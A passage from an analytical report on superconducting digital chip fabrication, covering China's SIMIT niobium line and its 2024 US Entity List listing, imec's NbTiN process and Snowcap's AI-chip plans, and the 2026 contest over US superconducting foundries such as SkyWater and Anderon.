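The thinner barrier is also harder to control. If the exposure is 10% too low, J is about 17% too high at α = 1.5, compared with 5% at α = 0.46. To keep J within 10% of its target, the operators have to keep the exposure within about 6%. The 2020 paper put α at 2.2 for high current densities, and the group revised it after adding many more measurements.

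SIMIT also had to change how it removes the barrier material around each junction. Many lines use an ion beam, but the beam can throw metal back onto the edges of the junction, where it lets current leak. For Nb03, the engineers dissolved the material in photoresist developer inside an automatic machine, which avoided the leaks but sometimes left black residue. For Nb04, they went back to the ion beam but first protected the junctions with 10 nanometres of silicon dioxide.

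Some of SIMIT's know-how came from abroad. The 2020 paper lists Masaaki Maezawa, a Japanese specialist, as a co-author based at SIMIT. Maezawa had published a library of SFQ cells for a 10 kA/cm² niobium process in 2007, and also worked on SIMIT's cell library. The 2023 paper thanks Maezawa for discussions. One experienced engineer can probably spare a new line much trial and error, and export controls on machines don't prevent that. The group also cites many of the process papers from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, HYPRES and the Japanese lines.

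Neither SIMIT paper gives the variation in critical current between junctions or the defect rate, the two figures that limit circuit size, although the engineers put test patterns on their wafers to monitor the process. The papers report only tests of small circuits at low frequency. An AND gate made in Nb03 worked with its supply current anywhere from 35% below to 40% above the design value, and most Nb04 gates tolerated about 40% either way. Those margins are comfortable for single gates, but all the gates in a large circuit have to work at the same setting.

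### How far behind Lincoln

When the Nb03 paper appeared in 2020, Lincoln had a process with eight niobium layers and 150-nanometre lines, about a tenth the width of SIMIT's narrowest. Lincoln's 2012 process already had one more niobium layer than Nb03. Li and colleagues put Nb03's integration density at about 10,000 junctions per square centimetre, compared with more than a million for the leading foreign fabrication lines.

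Nb04 is much closer to Lincoln's processes. Its wiring is slightly less advanced than that of Lincoln's 2014 process, with seven layers instead of eight and lines twice as wide. In wiring, then, SIMIT was about nine years behind in 2023. Nb04's critical current density is 50% higher than Lincoln's usual value, though well below that of Lincoln's self-shunted junctions. Delays to Lincoln's next process, SFQ7ee, also gave SIMIT more time to catch up.

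SIMIT took about seven years to get from its first work on SFQ fabrication to a planarized process with seven niobium layers. So a government that cannot use the American or Japanese lines can build a fairly good one in less than a decade, at a small cost by chip industry standards. SIMIT still has to show that its line can make large circuits.

### Circuits made in Shanghai

The largest digital circuit from SIMIT that Li and colleagues describe is an 8-bit arithmetic logic unit, the part of a processor that does sums and comparisons. It had on the order of a thousand junctions, while Japan's complete 8-bit processor had roughly 30 times as many. The SIMIT line had also made shift registers, adders and random-number generators with hundreds of junctions, and some of its circuits ran at more than 20 GHz.

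In 2018 the South China Morning Post, citing the Academy's website, reported that Chinese researchers had mass-produced chips with 10,000 junctions in 2017. At Nb03's stated density, a chip of the standard size, 5.2 millimetres square, would hold only about 2,700. The 2017 chips may have been larger, or may have held simple test arrays instead of logic, so the report is poor evidence that SIMIT could make a processor with 10,000 junctions.

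Later work at SIMIT concentrated on making the basic parts reliable. In *超导单磁通量子数字电路的全加器设计与应用探索*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2023) designed two full adders (circuits that add two bits and a carry) for Nb03, to give others a tested block to reuse in larger circuits. Both worked, and the better one ran at up to 22 GHz. By 2021 SIMIT's cell library had more than 20 kinds of circuit, all tested at low frequency, and its engineers had adapted an open-source simulator, PSCAN2, to help design with them.

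SIMIT also makes chips for outside designers, so its line is in practice a research foundry. The Academy's Institute of Computing Technology in Beijing and the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China have both designed circuits for it. Xie said in 2023 that SIMIT welcomed scientific collaborators from China and abroad.

The Beijing institute has proposed far larger designs than the ones Li and colleagues list as tested. The proposals include an 8-bit processor and a unit for multiplying matrices, the main operation in neural networks. The matrix unit would handle 32-bit numbers four bits at a time. This takes eight steps instead of one but needs much less hardware, which makes sense when junctions are fast but scarce.

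Researchers with ties to the line have also worked on neuromorphic chips. *SUSHI* (2023) describes one made of SFQ circuits, which suit this approach because they send information as short pulses, as nerve cells do. Three of its authors, Niu, Ying and Ren, also worked on Nb03, so SIMIT probably made the chip. Later work on such circuits includes a digital processing element for spiking neural networks, published in 2025, and *Programmable superconducting neuron with intrinsic in-memory computation and dual-timescale plasticity* (2026), which cites both earlier designs. The Shanghai line can't be credited with these newer designs unless it is known to have fabricated them.

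Li and colleagues report that SIMIT makes all of China's SFQ circuits. The National Institute of Metrology in Beijing, which makes voltage standards, has the closest thing to a second line. It has integrated about 400,000 junctions, and one of its working devices has more than 70,000. Like the voltage standards that HYPRES sold, its devices are long chains of identical junctions with no logic. Still, the institute can make junctions in large numbers, which would help if China wanted another digital line. Several universities and institutes make aluminium junctions for amplifiers that read qubits, but their equipment is much less relevant to digital circuits.

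### The May 2024 listing

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added 37 Chinese organisations to its Entity List, effective 9 May 2024 (*Additions of Entities to the Entity List*, 2024). It listed 22 of them, including SIMIT, for quantum technology, on the grounds that they had acquired, or tried to acquire, American items to advance China's quantum capabilities, which have military applications.

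The reason does not mention superconducting computers or AI, but SIMIT was deeply involved in quantum research. Long-distance quantum communication experiments used its photon detectors, and so did Jiuzhang, a Chinese quantum computer that works with light. The 2021 version of Jiuzhang had 144 of them. In 2020 SIMIT also made an amplifier of the kind used to read superconducting qubits, using the same niobium trilayer as its digital circuits.

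The listing still covers the digital line because it applies to the whole institute. Anyone sending any item subject to US export rules to any SIMIT laboratory needs a licence. The rules cover American goods, software and unpublished technical information, and some foreign products that contain American parts or depend on American technology. The bureau reviews applications with a presumption of denial, so it will normally refuse them. Shipments already under way on 9 May could go ahead without a licence only if they were completed before 10 June.

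A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, can add an organisation to the list by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one.

The same rule restricts some Chinese organisations that might help SIMIT replace American equipment. They include China Electronics Technology Group's 45th Research Institute (a state institute for semiconductor equipment) and CSIC Pride (a Nanjing maker of low-temperature equipment). Both can still sell to SIMIT, but they too now need licences for American parts.

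### What the rule could deny a running line

Under the rule, SIMIT keeps the machines it already owns and can still read Lincoln's papers, since US export rules don't cover published research. It could lose access to new American equipment and to the spare parts, software updates and technical help that keep older machines working. A line can run for some time without these, but a broken vacuum pump or power supply can stop a step that every wafer has to go through.

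How much this would hurt SIMIT depends on who made its machines, and it identifies only a few of the makers in its papers. In the 2020 paper, it names two American instruments: a Quantum Design system for measuring films at low temperature and a Frontier Semiconductor tool for measuring stress. Both helped develop the recipe, but neither makes any part of a circuit. SIMIT could do the low-temperature measurements with four wires and a bath of liquid helium, which is how it already tests its junctions.

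The most important machine the papers identify is a Japanese stepper. Nb03 used a 365-nanometre stepper, and by 2023 SIMIT had a new model from Canon. The 2023 paper calls the Canon machine "i-line", which normally means 365 nanometres, but gives its wavelength as 248 nanometres, the same as Lincoln's Canon stepper. SIMIT therefore had a stepper that could print much finer lines than Nb04's one micrometre before the US rule took effect. The rule would cover a replacement from Japan only if it contained enough American parts or technology.

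The papers do not name the makers of SIMIT's sputtering, etching, oxide and polishing machines. Lincoln's come from American companies, and if SIMIT's do too, the rule could do the most damage here. The institute could look for Japanese, European or Chinese substitutes, but a different sputtering or polishing machine would need new settings, and the engineers would have to repeat some of the tests of film stress, roughness and oxidation that went into Nb03 and Nb04. The rule is therefore more likely to slow development of a finer process than to shut down existing ones.

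Chinese physicists expected serious harm. Peng's *China’s quantum tech ‘core strength’ targeted by latest US trade blacklist*, published just after the announcement, quotes Yin Zhangqi of the Beijing Institute of Technology, who said the impact would be "huge" because the list now included almost all of China's main quantum research groups. Others worried about access to advanced equipment and about academic exchanges. These predictions were about quantum research in general, some of which needs more specialised equipment than a niobium line does.

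The line's published results cannot settle the matter, because Nb04, the 22 GHz adder and SUSHI all date from before the listing. A large Nb04 circuit from wafers made in 2025 or later would be better evidence, as would a process with narrower lines than Nb04. Long delays in either would be harder to interpret, because SIMIT had missed its 2022 target before it was added to the Entity List.

The ban may also have made the Academy more willing to pay for the line. In 2018, when the United States was threatening to cut off chip exports to the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE, Zheng said the trade war would only strengthen China's determination to develop superconducting computers.

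## imec, Snowcap and the move to standard 300 mm factories for AI chips

The American, Japanese and Chinese digital lines make their circuits from niobium, which most silicon factories keep out of their machines. Imec, a semiconductor research centre in Leuven, Belgium, is trying to make the circuits from niobium titanium nitride (NbTiN) instead, on the 300-millimetre wafers that advanced silicon factories use. If this works, a company could order superconducting AI chips from an ordinary silicon factory, and control of the niobium lines would matter much less.

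The programme is small for its ambition. Rouse (2026), in *From SFQ to Quantum Sensing*, counts slightly more than 25 people in two teams. The Belgian team makes the devices, and a team in Florida designs the circuits and tests them at cryogenic temperatures. Their funders include Osceola County in Florida, the US Department of Energy and the US Army Research Office, so American public money, some of it military, also helps pay for this European line.

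### Why imec replaced niobium

Heat was one reason, because niobium junctions do not survive the 400 °C or so at which silicon factories process wiring. According to *Inductorless Fast Phase Logic* (Razmkhah, Holmes and Pedram, 2026), this limits density because silicon oxide deposited at low temperature fills narrow gaps badly, so wires must be further apart. *Scaling NbTiN-based ac-powered Josephson digital to 400Mdevices/cm2* (Herr, Herr and colleagues, 2023) cites NbTiN films that survived 1,000 °C. Imec's own process goes up to 420 °C.

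The titanium makes the film more consistent by stabilising its crystal structure. Plain niobium nitride has the right structure only within a narrow range of compositions, so its properties vary across a wafer and from run to run. The film with titanium is also smoother than niobium and has smaller grains, which helps when the wires are very narrow. Other groups have made NbTiN wires 10 nanometres wide and 10 nanometres thick that still superconduct.

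NbTiN also has high kinetic inductance, the property that Lincoln is trying to exploit with niobium nitride in its unfinished SFQ7ee process. For a thin film, the inductance of each square of wire is approximately

L = μ₀λ²/t,

where λ is the distance a magnetic field penetrates the superconductor and t is the thickness of the film. The 2023 paper gives λ as 380 nanometres, so a film 50 nanometres thick has about 3.6 picohenries per square. A junction of 100 microamperes typically needs 6.6 picohenries, or 1.8 squares. In a wire 50 nanometres wide, that is a length of about 90 nanometres. Lincoln's corresponding estimates are 11.6 micrometres for a niobium wire 250 nanometres wide and 0.53 micrometres for niobium nitride of the same width. The inductor, which takes up most of the room in Lincoln's densest cells, almost disappears.

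Short kinetic inductors make poor transformers, so imec redesigned the power supply so that the junctions no longer need transformers to receive their current.

### The junctions, capacitors and wires

Imec's junctions have a barrier of amorphous (non-crystalline) silicon. Herr and colleagues report that this barrier can carry ten times the critical current density of an aluminium oxide barrier while being four times as thick. The extra thickness should avoid the leakage and added variation of Lincoln's self-shunted junctions. The silicon junctions also have less capacitance, so they need little damping, and the 2023 design puts the remaining resistance in a ring around the junction. A junction with its ring and lower contact would fit in 0.25 square micrometres, compared with about 12 for Lincoln's ordinary junctions with their resistors and contacts.

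The design supplies power as a 30 GHz alternating current, which also acts as the clock. Earlier circuits of this kind used a transformer at every junction. The Herrs estimate that these transformers limit density to about 4 million junctions per square centimetre, though Lincoln's densest test cells have exceeded that. Imec replaces each transformer with a small capacitor made of hafnium zirconium oxide, an insulator that stores a lot of charge in a small area.

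A hundred junctions share one tile, which is 5 micrometres on a side. The tile's 108-picohenry inductor and total capacitance of 0.26 picofarads resonate at 30 GHz. Millions of linked tiles have to resonate together, but small manufacturing differences would give them different resonant frequencies. The capacitors are therefore tunable, and a steady voltage can change their capacitance by about 10%, which shifts the frequency by about 5%.

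How much power reaches the junctions depends on how much the capacitors waste. The paper gives the efficiency as

η = 1 / [1 + I² tan δ / (4π α f² C E)].

Here I is the bias current of a tile (2.94 mA), f is the frequency, C is the tile's capacitance and E is the energy its junctions use when all of them switch (2.87 × 10⁻¹⁸ J). α is the share of junctions that switch in each cycle, and tan δ measures the loss in the capacitors. With tan δ at 10⁻⁴, the efficiency is about 90% if every junction switches and 65% at a more realistic α of 0.21. At the same α, it would fall to about 17% with tan δ at 10⁻³, which is roughly the loss in the silicon dioxide capacitors of niobium processes. In 2023 the group still had to measure the loss of its new capacitors at low temperature. Rouse's later timeline lists them as meeting their specification at high frequency.

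For the wiring, imec adapted semi-damascene, a method it had developed for ruthenium wires in advanced silicon chips. Standard copper wiring is made by filling trenches in the insulation with metal and polishing off the excess. In semi-damascene, the metal fills shallow via holes and covers the surface, and the wires are then etched out of that top film. Niobium production lines already do something similar, but imec's scanners use 193-nanometre light through a film of water, which lets them print much finer features. The width of imec's 50-nanometre wires varied by only 1% (one standard deviation) across a 300-millimetre wafer.

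### Pulse-conserving logic

*Superconducting Pulse Conserving Logic and Josephson-SRAM* (Herr, Josephsen and Herr, 2023) describes the logic family used in the circuits planned for this process. A positive pulse means a signal has changed to 1, and a negative pulse means it has changed back to 0. A signal that stays the same sends no pulse and uses no switching energy.

Every pulse that enters a gate also leaves it. In a gate with two inputs, the first positive pulse goes to one output and the second to the other. The first output is therefore 1 if either input is 1 (OR), and the second is 1 only if both are (AND). A three-input gate works the same way, with a middle output that is 1 if at least two inputs are (majority).

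These gates cannot turn a 1 into a 0, an operation that has always been slow in pulse logic. The designers therefore send every signal on two lines, one for the value and one for its opposite, and invert it by swapping the lines. This duplicates a lot of hardware. A full adder takes 70 junctions, and the designers estimate that their circuits need about twice as many junctions as a silicon version needs transistors. In return, a signal could pass through 12 levels of logic in one cycle of the 30 GHz clock, whereas most SFQ gates each have to wait for a clock pulse.

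### From the 2023 design to the 2026 circuit

The 2023 design has 16 superconducting layers and 400 million junctions per square centimetre. That density is one square centimetre divided by the junction's area of 0.25 square micrometres, so it assumes that junctions fill the whole chip and that all the capacitors and wiring fit above and below them.

At the time, imec had made only two layers of wires, with a critical current density of about 8 milliamperes per square micrometre. The power network needs wires 200 nanometres square with a critical current of up to 5 milliamperes, or 125 per square micrometre, so the first wires fell short by a factor of about 15. The same paper has encouraging images of trapped flux. In a patterned film 180 micrometres on a side, every vortex that stayed in the film over 15 cooldowns sat in one of the holes made to trap vortices. Unpatterned strips trapped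 vortices at particular defects, as niobium does.

In December 2024 imec presented the three components at a major electronics conference. *NbTiN based two-metal level semi-damascene interconnects, Josephson junctions and capacitors* (2024) reports wires that carried more than 120 milliamperes per square micrometre, almost exactly what the power network needs. The capacitors provided 28 femtofarads per square micrometre, so the 2.6 femtofarads needed for an average junction would take up about 0.09 square micrometres and fit easily in the space allowed.

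The junctions were close to their target too, with more than 800 microamperes per square micrometre against the 1,000 that the logic designs assumed, but they may be slower than planned. Each pulse has a fixed area, Φ₀, so it lasts roughly Φ₀ divided by its voltage. The design assumed 1.8 millivolts, which gives 1.1 picoseconds. The measured product of critical current and resistance was about 1.1 millivolts, which suggests nearly 2 picoseconds. Slower junctions would leave time for fewer levels of logic in each clock cycle.

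By 2025 imec had added a third wiring layer, and in September 2026 it presented a circuit with three metal layers at the Applied Superconductivity Conference. Electronics For You's *Superconducting Circuits Reach Record Density* gives the circuit's density as 3.8 million junctions per square centimetre. The smallest junctions were 150 nanometres across and the narrowest wires 30 nanometres.

| | 2023 design | Components shown by 2025 | 2026 circuit |
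|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting layers | 16 | 2 to 3 (wiring) | 3 |
| Narrowest wire (nm) | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Smallest junction (nm across) | 210 | 210 | 150 |
| Junctions per cm² | 400 million | – | 3.8 million |

Lincoln had reported 13 million junctions per square centimetre by 2020, and one of its working registers, with 365,000 junctions, had a density of 4.16 million, so imec's 3.8 million is not a record. The word "record" comes from the headline. Adhimi (2026), in *Imec scales NbTiN superconducting circuits to 30nm*, reports that imec claims a world first only for the wires. That claim looks sound for wiring in a digital process, since Lincoln's narrowest lines are five times as wide. Adhimi calls the 3.8 million a "design density", as does Ojanperä in *Suprajohtava piiri voi ratkaista CMOSin teho-ongelman*. This probably means how closely the layout packs the junctions, and we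 can't tell from it how many junctions the circuit has or how many of them work.

The comparison with Lincoln may be unfair to imec, because Lincoln's figures come from shift registers made in a process with eight niobium layers, and imec had only three. Logic is also much less dense than a register. Razmkhah and colleagues cite a 32-bit multiplier in Lincoln's SFQ5ee process that needs 550 square millimetres and about 85 amperes. At a typical 0.12 milliamperes per junction, that current implies around 700,000 junctions, or only 130,000 per square centimetre. If imec could make irregular logic at 3.8 million junctions per square centimetre, it would be far ahead of Lincoln's multiplier, but it has not yet announced such a circuit.

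At a density of 3.8 million junctions per square centimetre, each junction has about 26 square micrometres of space, and a junction 150 nanometres across fills less than a thousandth of that. Shrinking the junctions further would therefore achieve little at present. It could also cause trouble, because at 1,000 microamperes per square micrometre a 150-nanometre junction carries only about 18 microamperes, half the minimum in imec's own design. Adding layers would help much more. Rouse's roadmap, which runs to 2030, has five to seven layers in its last stage and doesn't include the 16-layer stack. It does include a version of the process for multi-project wafers.

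### How large a useful AI chip would be

Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the results. The basic part of an AI accelerator is the multiply-accumulate unit, a circuit that does this once per clock cycle. Herr and colleagues put a 16-bit unit at 14,330 junctions. That total may be too high, because the two main parts they itemise, the multiplier and the accumulator, add up to only 8,447, and they describe the rest as small. Using the smaller number would cut the areas below by about 40%.

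A reasonable test case is an array of 128 by 128 units, the size Google has used in several of its AI chips. It has 16,384 units and about 235 million junctions. At 30 GHz it would perform about 980 trillion operations a second, counting multiplication and addition separately, which is roughly the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. The table gives the area this array would need and the memory that would fit in a square centimetre at eight junctions per bit, as in the Herrs' memory design.

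| Junctions per cm² | One unit (mm²) | Whole array (cm²) | Memory per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 million (imec, 2026) | 0.38 | 62 | 59 kilobytes |
| 13 million (Lincoln's densest cell) | 0.11 | 18 | 203 kilobytes |
| 400 million (imec's 2023 design) | 0.0036 | 0.59 | 6.25 megabytes |

A standard scanner exposes at most about 8.6 square centimetres at a time, so at imec's 2026 density the array would need at least eight chips of that size. At 400 million junctions per square centimetre, it would fit on one small chip. Even if only half the junction sites were usable, as the Herrs assume for logic, it would need about 1.2 square centimetres.

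The foundry would also have to make nearly all of those junctions work. At about one defect per million junctions, the best rate Lincoln has measured, the array would have around 235 defects. Only about 1.4% of units would contain a defect, but only about 16% of rows would be free of them, so replacing whole rows with spares would not be enough. The designers would need a way to bypass single units, which adds junctions and wiring.

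This calculation covers only stray defects. The junctions' critical currents also have to be uniform, and Razmkhah and colleagues write that nobody has yet shown that NbTiN junctions vary little enough. They have an interest in the answer because they are developing their own NbTiN process. Their logic circuits use stacks of junctions instead of wire inductors.

### The memory problem

An accelerator has to store the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A language model with a billion weights, which is small by current standards, takes up 2 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. The Herrs expect their memory to reach 4 megabytes per square centimetre, counting the circuits that find and read each bit. At that density, the memory for this small model would cover 500 square centimetres, about 70% of a 300-millimetre wafer. At the density of the 2026 circuit, it would cover about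 74 wafers.

The memory would still be a considerable advance if built. Its cell would measure 1 by 2 micrometres, making it 600 times as dense as a comparable older cell in a 250-nanometre niobium process, and would run at the same 30 GHz as the logic. Most of the improvement comes from the inductors. The designers attribute a factor of 25 to narrower wires and another factor of 10 to the new material. But 4 megabytes is enough only for the data the processor is currently using.

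The fast clock makes this worse. To keep one edge of the 128-by-128 array supplied with 16-bit numbers, the memory has to deliver 128 two-byte numbers 30 billion times a second, or 7.7 terabytes a second. Imec plans to stack memory chips next to the logic at 4 kelvin and to put ordinary memory chips (DRAM) at 77 kelvin, where cooling takes far less energy, with a fast link between the two. The Herrs say that system performance will depend on the capacity of the 77-kelvin DRAM and the speed of the link, both of which were still research topics in 2023.

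So besides wafers of fast logic, a company building these accelerators would need dense superconducting memory, resistance-free connections between stacked chips, and design software from its suppliers. Imec is working on all three. Its software converts a circuit description written for silicon into pulse-conserving logic, doubles the signal lines and inserts the extra parts that keep pulses in step.

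### Imec's modelled gains

The Herrs compared their multiply-accumulate unit with one in the TPUv4i, a Google AI chip made in a 7-nanometre process. The superconducting unit would be 11 times as large, at 6,700 square micrometres, but its clock would be 29 times as fast, so it would do 2.6 times as much work per unit of area. They estimated its energy efficiency at 69 operations per picojoule, including refrigeration, about 22 times the Google chip's 3.1.

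The area result depends entirely on the 2023 process. At 3.8 million junctions per square centimetre, the same unit would do about 1/22 as much work per unit of area as the Google chip.

The energy result is less sensitive to density, but it has assumptions of its own. The fabrication paper allows 2.87 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per switch and has 21% of the junctions switching in each cycle. One multiply-accumulate step then takes

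14,330 × 0.21 × 2.87 × 10⁻²⁰ J ≈ 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ J.

This rises to 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules with the paper's assumed 325 watts of refrigeration per watt of heat. If each step counts as two operations, the result is 71 operations per picojoule, close to the published 69. The calculation seems to omit losses in the power network. At the 65% efficiency the same group calculated, the gain would fall from 22 times to about 15. The energy per switch may also be optimistic, because it is only about a third of what I × Φ₀ gives for the design's average junction.

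Refrigeration matters even more, because the figure of 325 watts assumes a very large helium plant, and a small cooler would reduce the gain to a factor of about two. The model therefore describes a large data centre, and it doesn't support imec's hope of shrinking a data centre to the size of a shoebox unless the shoebox is connected to a large refrigerator. The 7-nanometre chip used for comparison is also no longer a demanding benchmark, since silicon chips have advanced by several generations.

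For a complete system, the Herrs project a gain of up to 100 times, because superconducting wires would save much of the energy that silicon systems spend on moving data. According to Ojanperä, imec still used that number in 2026 and added estimates of up to 1,000 times for computing density and bandwidth. All of these figures come from models. Imec has measured the properties of wires, junctions and capacitors, but has not yet reported the speed or energy use of a working processor, or even of a single multiply-accumulate unit.

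### The Herrs and Snowcap Compute

Anna and Quentin Herr, a physicist and a circuit designer, have worked on this problem at three organisations. Anna Herr trained at Moscow State University and taught at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden before joining the US defence company Northrop Grumman, according to SLAC's *Anna Herr, Ph.D*. There the Herrs helped develop reciprocal quantum logic, an earlier logic family powered by alternating current. Its circuits reached 40,000 junctions at 3 GHz, but the transformers that powered them were too big for the circuits to scale much further. The 2023 design uses capacitors to address this limit.

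They developed the NbTiN design at imec, then left to help found Snowcap Compute, a Palo Alto company where Quentin is chief technology officer and Anna is chief science officer. Reuters' *Snowcap Compute raises $23 million for superconducting AI chips* reported its launch in June 2025. The venture firm Playground Global led the investment, and Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, joined the board. Unadjusted for inflation, $23 million is about what IBM spent on its Josephson programme in a single year in the early 1980s, so Snowcap could hardly pay for its own factory.

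Snowcap doesn't intend to build its own factory. Michael Lafferty, its chief executive, told Reuters that a standard factory can make the chips. Snowcap expects them to deliver 25 times the performance per watt of today's best chips, including the power used for cooling. This is close to the gain in the Herrs' 2023 model but more ambitious, because the comparison is with newer silicon.

eeNews Europe's *Snowcap raises 23m for super cooled computing* describes Snowcap's process as standard and free of exotic materials, while Reuters calls the NbTiN it uses an exotic metal whose key ingredients come from Brazil and Canada. Metal supply is unlikely to be a serious constraint, because sixteen complete films, each 100 nanometres thick, would put only about a gram of NbTiN on a 300-millimetre wafer, though sputtering wastes some more.

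Getting a factory to accept the material could be harder. Imec has shown that the process works with standard wafers, tools and temperatures, but a factory's owner still has to let a new metal into its machines or set some machines aside for it. The owner would want enough orders to justify that, and the market for superconducting chips isn't yet big enough to provide them. The factory would also need immersion scanners, which only ASML and the Japanese company Nikon make. Niobium lines can use much older equipment, so the new process would replace one kind of dependence with dependence on these two suppliers.

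Snowcap planned to have its first basic chip by the end of 2026, with complete systems later. It is not publicly clear whether any factory has made wafers for Snowcap, or which one. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of a finished chip.

On 1 December 2026 imec announced another collaboration, this time with Great Sky, a company founded by former researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Imec has also invested in the company. According to Photonics Online's *Great Sky Partners With imec To Develop Next-Generation Superconducting AI Chips*, Great Sky's chips are analogue neural networks that communicate with single photons, so they do not use pulse-conserving logic. The partners plan proof-of-concept chips that combine superconducting circuits with ordinary transistors. Imec's process can evidently serve more than one design, but for now outsiders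 get access by partnering with imec. Michael Peeters, an imec vice president, said imec was also working on NbTiN with foundries and large data centre operators, but did not name any.

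## The 2026 dispute over access to SkyWater and the new federally funded foundries

Snowcap still has to find a silicon factory that will accept its superconducting material. D-Wave found one for niobium about a decade ago, in Bloomington, Minnesota. SkyWater Technology now runs that factory and still makes D-Wave's quantum processors there. In July 2026 IonQ, a D-Wave competitor, bought SkyWater after American officials argued over whether IonQ should have to guarantee other companies access. The purchase is the clearest case so far of one company gaining control of a superconducting foundry that its rivals use.

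### D-Wave's place in the Bloomington factory

SkyWater was formed in 2017 from a unit of Cypress Semiconductor, which had owned its factory, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). D-Wave stayed on as a customer. The factory uses 200-millimetre wafers, as MIT Lincoln Laboratory does. It made the prototype of D-Wave's Advantage2 annealing processor, which D-Wave used in 2025 to run simulations of magnetic materials that would be impractical on an ordinary supercomputer.

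D-Wave owns its process, but this gives it only limited independence from SkyWater. According to the companies' joint announcement (SkyWater, 2025), D-Wave contributes its knowledge of superconducting materials and devices, while SkyWater's engineers handle thin films, materials engineering and process integration, which means fitting the steps together so that later ones don't damage the results of earlier ones. SkyWater's employees therefore hold some of the know-how, and the process settings suit SkyWater's machines. If D-Wave moved its process elsewhere, it would have to work out many of those settings again.

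Alan Baratz, D-Wave's chief executive, called the partnership "instrumental" to the 2025 result. D-Wave will probably need the factory even more for its next machines. The Quantum Insider's *D-Wave Finalizes $100M U.S. Government Agreement for Quantum Computing R&D* reports plans for an annealing system with 100,000 qubits, about 20 times as many as the current Advantage computers have.

SkyWater depends much less on D-Wave. It also makes sensors, power devices, photonic chips and radiation-hardened circuits, and quantum computing brings in only a small part of its revenue.

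### QuamCore's SFQ control chips

In November 2025, SkyWater signed a contract with QuamCore, an Israeli company founded in 2022 that had raised about $35 million. The companies will develop a process for SFQ chips that control superconducting qubits, and SkyWater will make the chips. LaPedus reports in *SkyWater Inks Foundry Deal With Quantum Computer Startup* that the contract is worth several million dollars.

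QuamCore wants to put a million qubits in one refrigerator, where the present limit is about 5,000. It expects SFQ control to reduce the cabling by a factor of up to 1,000. The controllers are meant to work at temperatures as low as 10 millikelvin, where even a microwatt of heat is a noticeable load. SEEQC's control circuits used nanowatts per qubit. At one nanowatt each, a million qubits would need a milliwatt, a thousand times that load. QuamCore will therefore need circuits that use far less power, or have to put most of them in a warmer part of the refrigerator.

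The contract allows 12 to 18 months for the first milestones, which include test chips and a demonstration of working controllers, so they are due between November 2026 and May 2027. The contract shows that SkyWater is willing to make SFQ circuits, but judging how large or reliable they will be has to wait for those results.

Other designers may not be able to order the same process. SkyWater told LaPedus that it generally develops a process with each quantum customer, and that the process belongs to that customer. According to Miller (2025), in *SkyWater and QuamCore Team on SFQ Control for Quantum Chips*, the work with QuamCore will start from SkyWater's own superconducting process modules, which are tested groups of steps that it combines into a full process. So a later customer could probably use the same modules but would have to pay to combine them for its own circuits.

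### The letters of intent of May 2026

SkyWater was one of the few American foundries for superconducting chips when the federal government decided to pay for more. On 21 May 2026 the Commerce Department signed letters of intent to give nine companies a total of $2.013 billion under the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. The amounts in the table come from the department's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 9 Companies* (2026).

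| Company | Planned award ($ million) | What it makes or plans to make |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 1,000 | Foundry for superconducting quantum wafers |
| GlobalFoundries | 375 | Foundry for several kinds of quantum chip |
| D-Wave | 100 | Superconducting quantum computers |
| Rigetti | Up to 100 | Superconducting quantum computers |
| Atom Computing | 100 | Neutral-atom quantum computers |
| Infleqtion | 100 | Neutral-atom quantum computers |
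| PsiQuantum | 100 | Photonic quantum computers |
| Quantinuum | 100 | Trapped-ion quantum computers |
| Diraq | Up to 38 | Silicon-spin quantum computers |

The GlobalFoundries plant is meant to make superconducting, trapped-ion, photonic, topological and silicon-spin chips. These need very different materials and devices, so only part of the $375 million is likely to help anyone who works with superconductors.

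The government asked for a non-controlling minority stake in each of the nine companies in return for the money. Tom's Hardware's *IBM spins off America's first quantum chip foundry* reports that GlobalFoundries disclosed a 1% federal stake and that Rigetti said the government would receive common stock at a 15% discount. IBM did not mention a stake in its May announcement or in its September announcement of the final award, so the size of the government's share in IBM's foundry is not public.

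The government's small, non-controlling stakes give it a financial interest in the companies' success but no right to decide which customers a foundry serves. Two of the companies, D-Wave and PsiQuantum, were among the SkyWater customers named in Quantum Computing Report's *IonQ to Acquire SkyWater Technology*. The government had no stake in SkyWater or IonQ.

### What Anderon will make

IBM's foundry is Anderon, a subsidiary in Albany, New York, whose chief executive is Mukesh Khare. IBM is putting in $1 billion to match the federal award. Anderon uses 300-millimetre wafers and sells manufacturing services to IBM and other companies.

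Anderon's first products are for quantum computers. IBM (2026) lists wafers for arrays of superconducting qubits, for carrying signals in and out, and for some of the parts that read the qubits' states. The initial process covers superconducting wiring, metal bumps and vias that run through the silicon. Some readout parts, such as amplifiers, can contain long chains of junctions, but IBM did not announce a process for digital logic. Anderon is therefore a qubit line that may later add other kinds of quantum chip.

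The Commerce Department and Anderon finalised the award on 16 September 2026. The amount was not reduced from the proposal, unlike Samsung's 2024 award, which fell from $6.4 billion to $4.75 billion before the final agreement. However, Nordqvist (2026), in *IBM-backed Anderon finalizes up to $1B US quantum foundry award*, describes the award as "up to" $1 billion and notes that it pays for research and development. D-Wave had signed a final agreement for up to $100 million eight days earlier. It is less clear whether GlobalFoundries has signed one.

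Anderon had its first wafers in production by September. It could start quickly because IBM was already making its quantum processors on 300-millimetre wafers at the Albany NanoTech Complex, a research site that IBM shares with other chip companies. IBM did not name any outside customers or give a date for deliveries to them. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote in July that the two new foundries would come online "over the next several years".

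Outside customers may also hesitate to use a foundry that belongs to IBM. Tom's Hardware compares Anderon with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes much of the industry's chips. TSMC's founder promised not to compete with its customers, but IBM can't promise that because it sells quantum computers. Anderon's most likely customers are other companies that build superconducting hardware, such as Rigetti, the Finnish company IQM and SEEQC, which would have to trust a much larger competitor with their designs. SkyWater's customers faced the same problem once IonQ wanted to buy it.

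### How IonQ bought SkyWater

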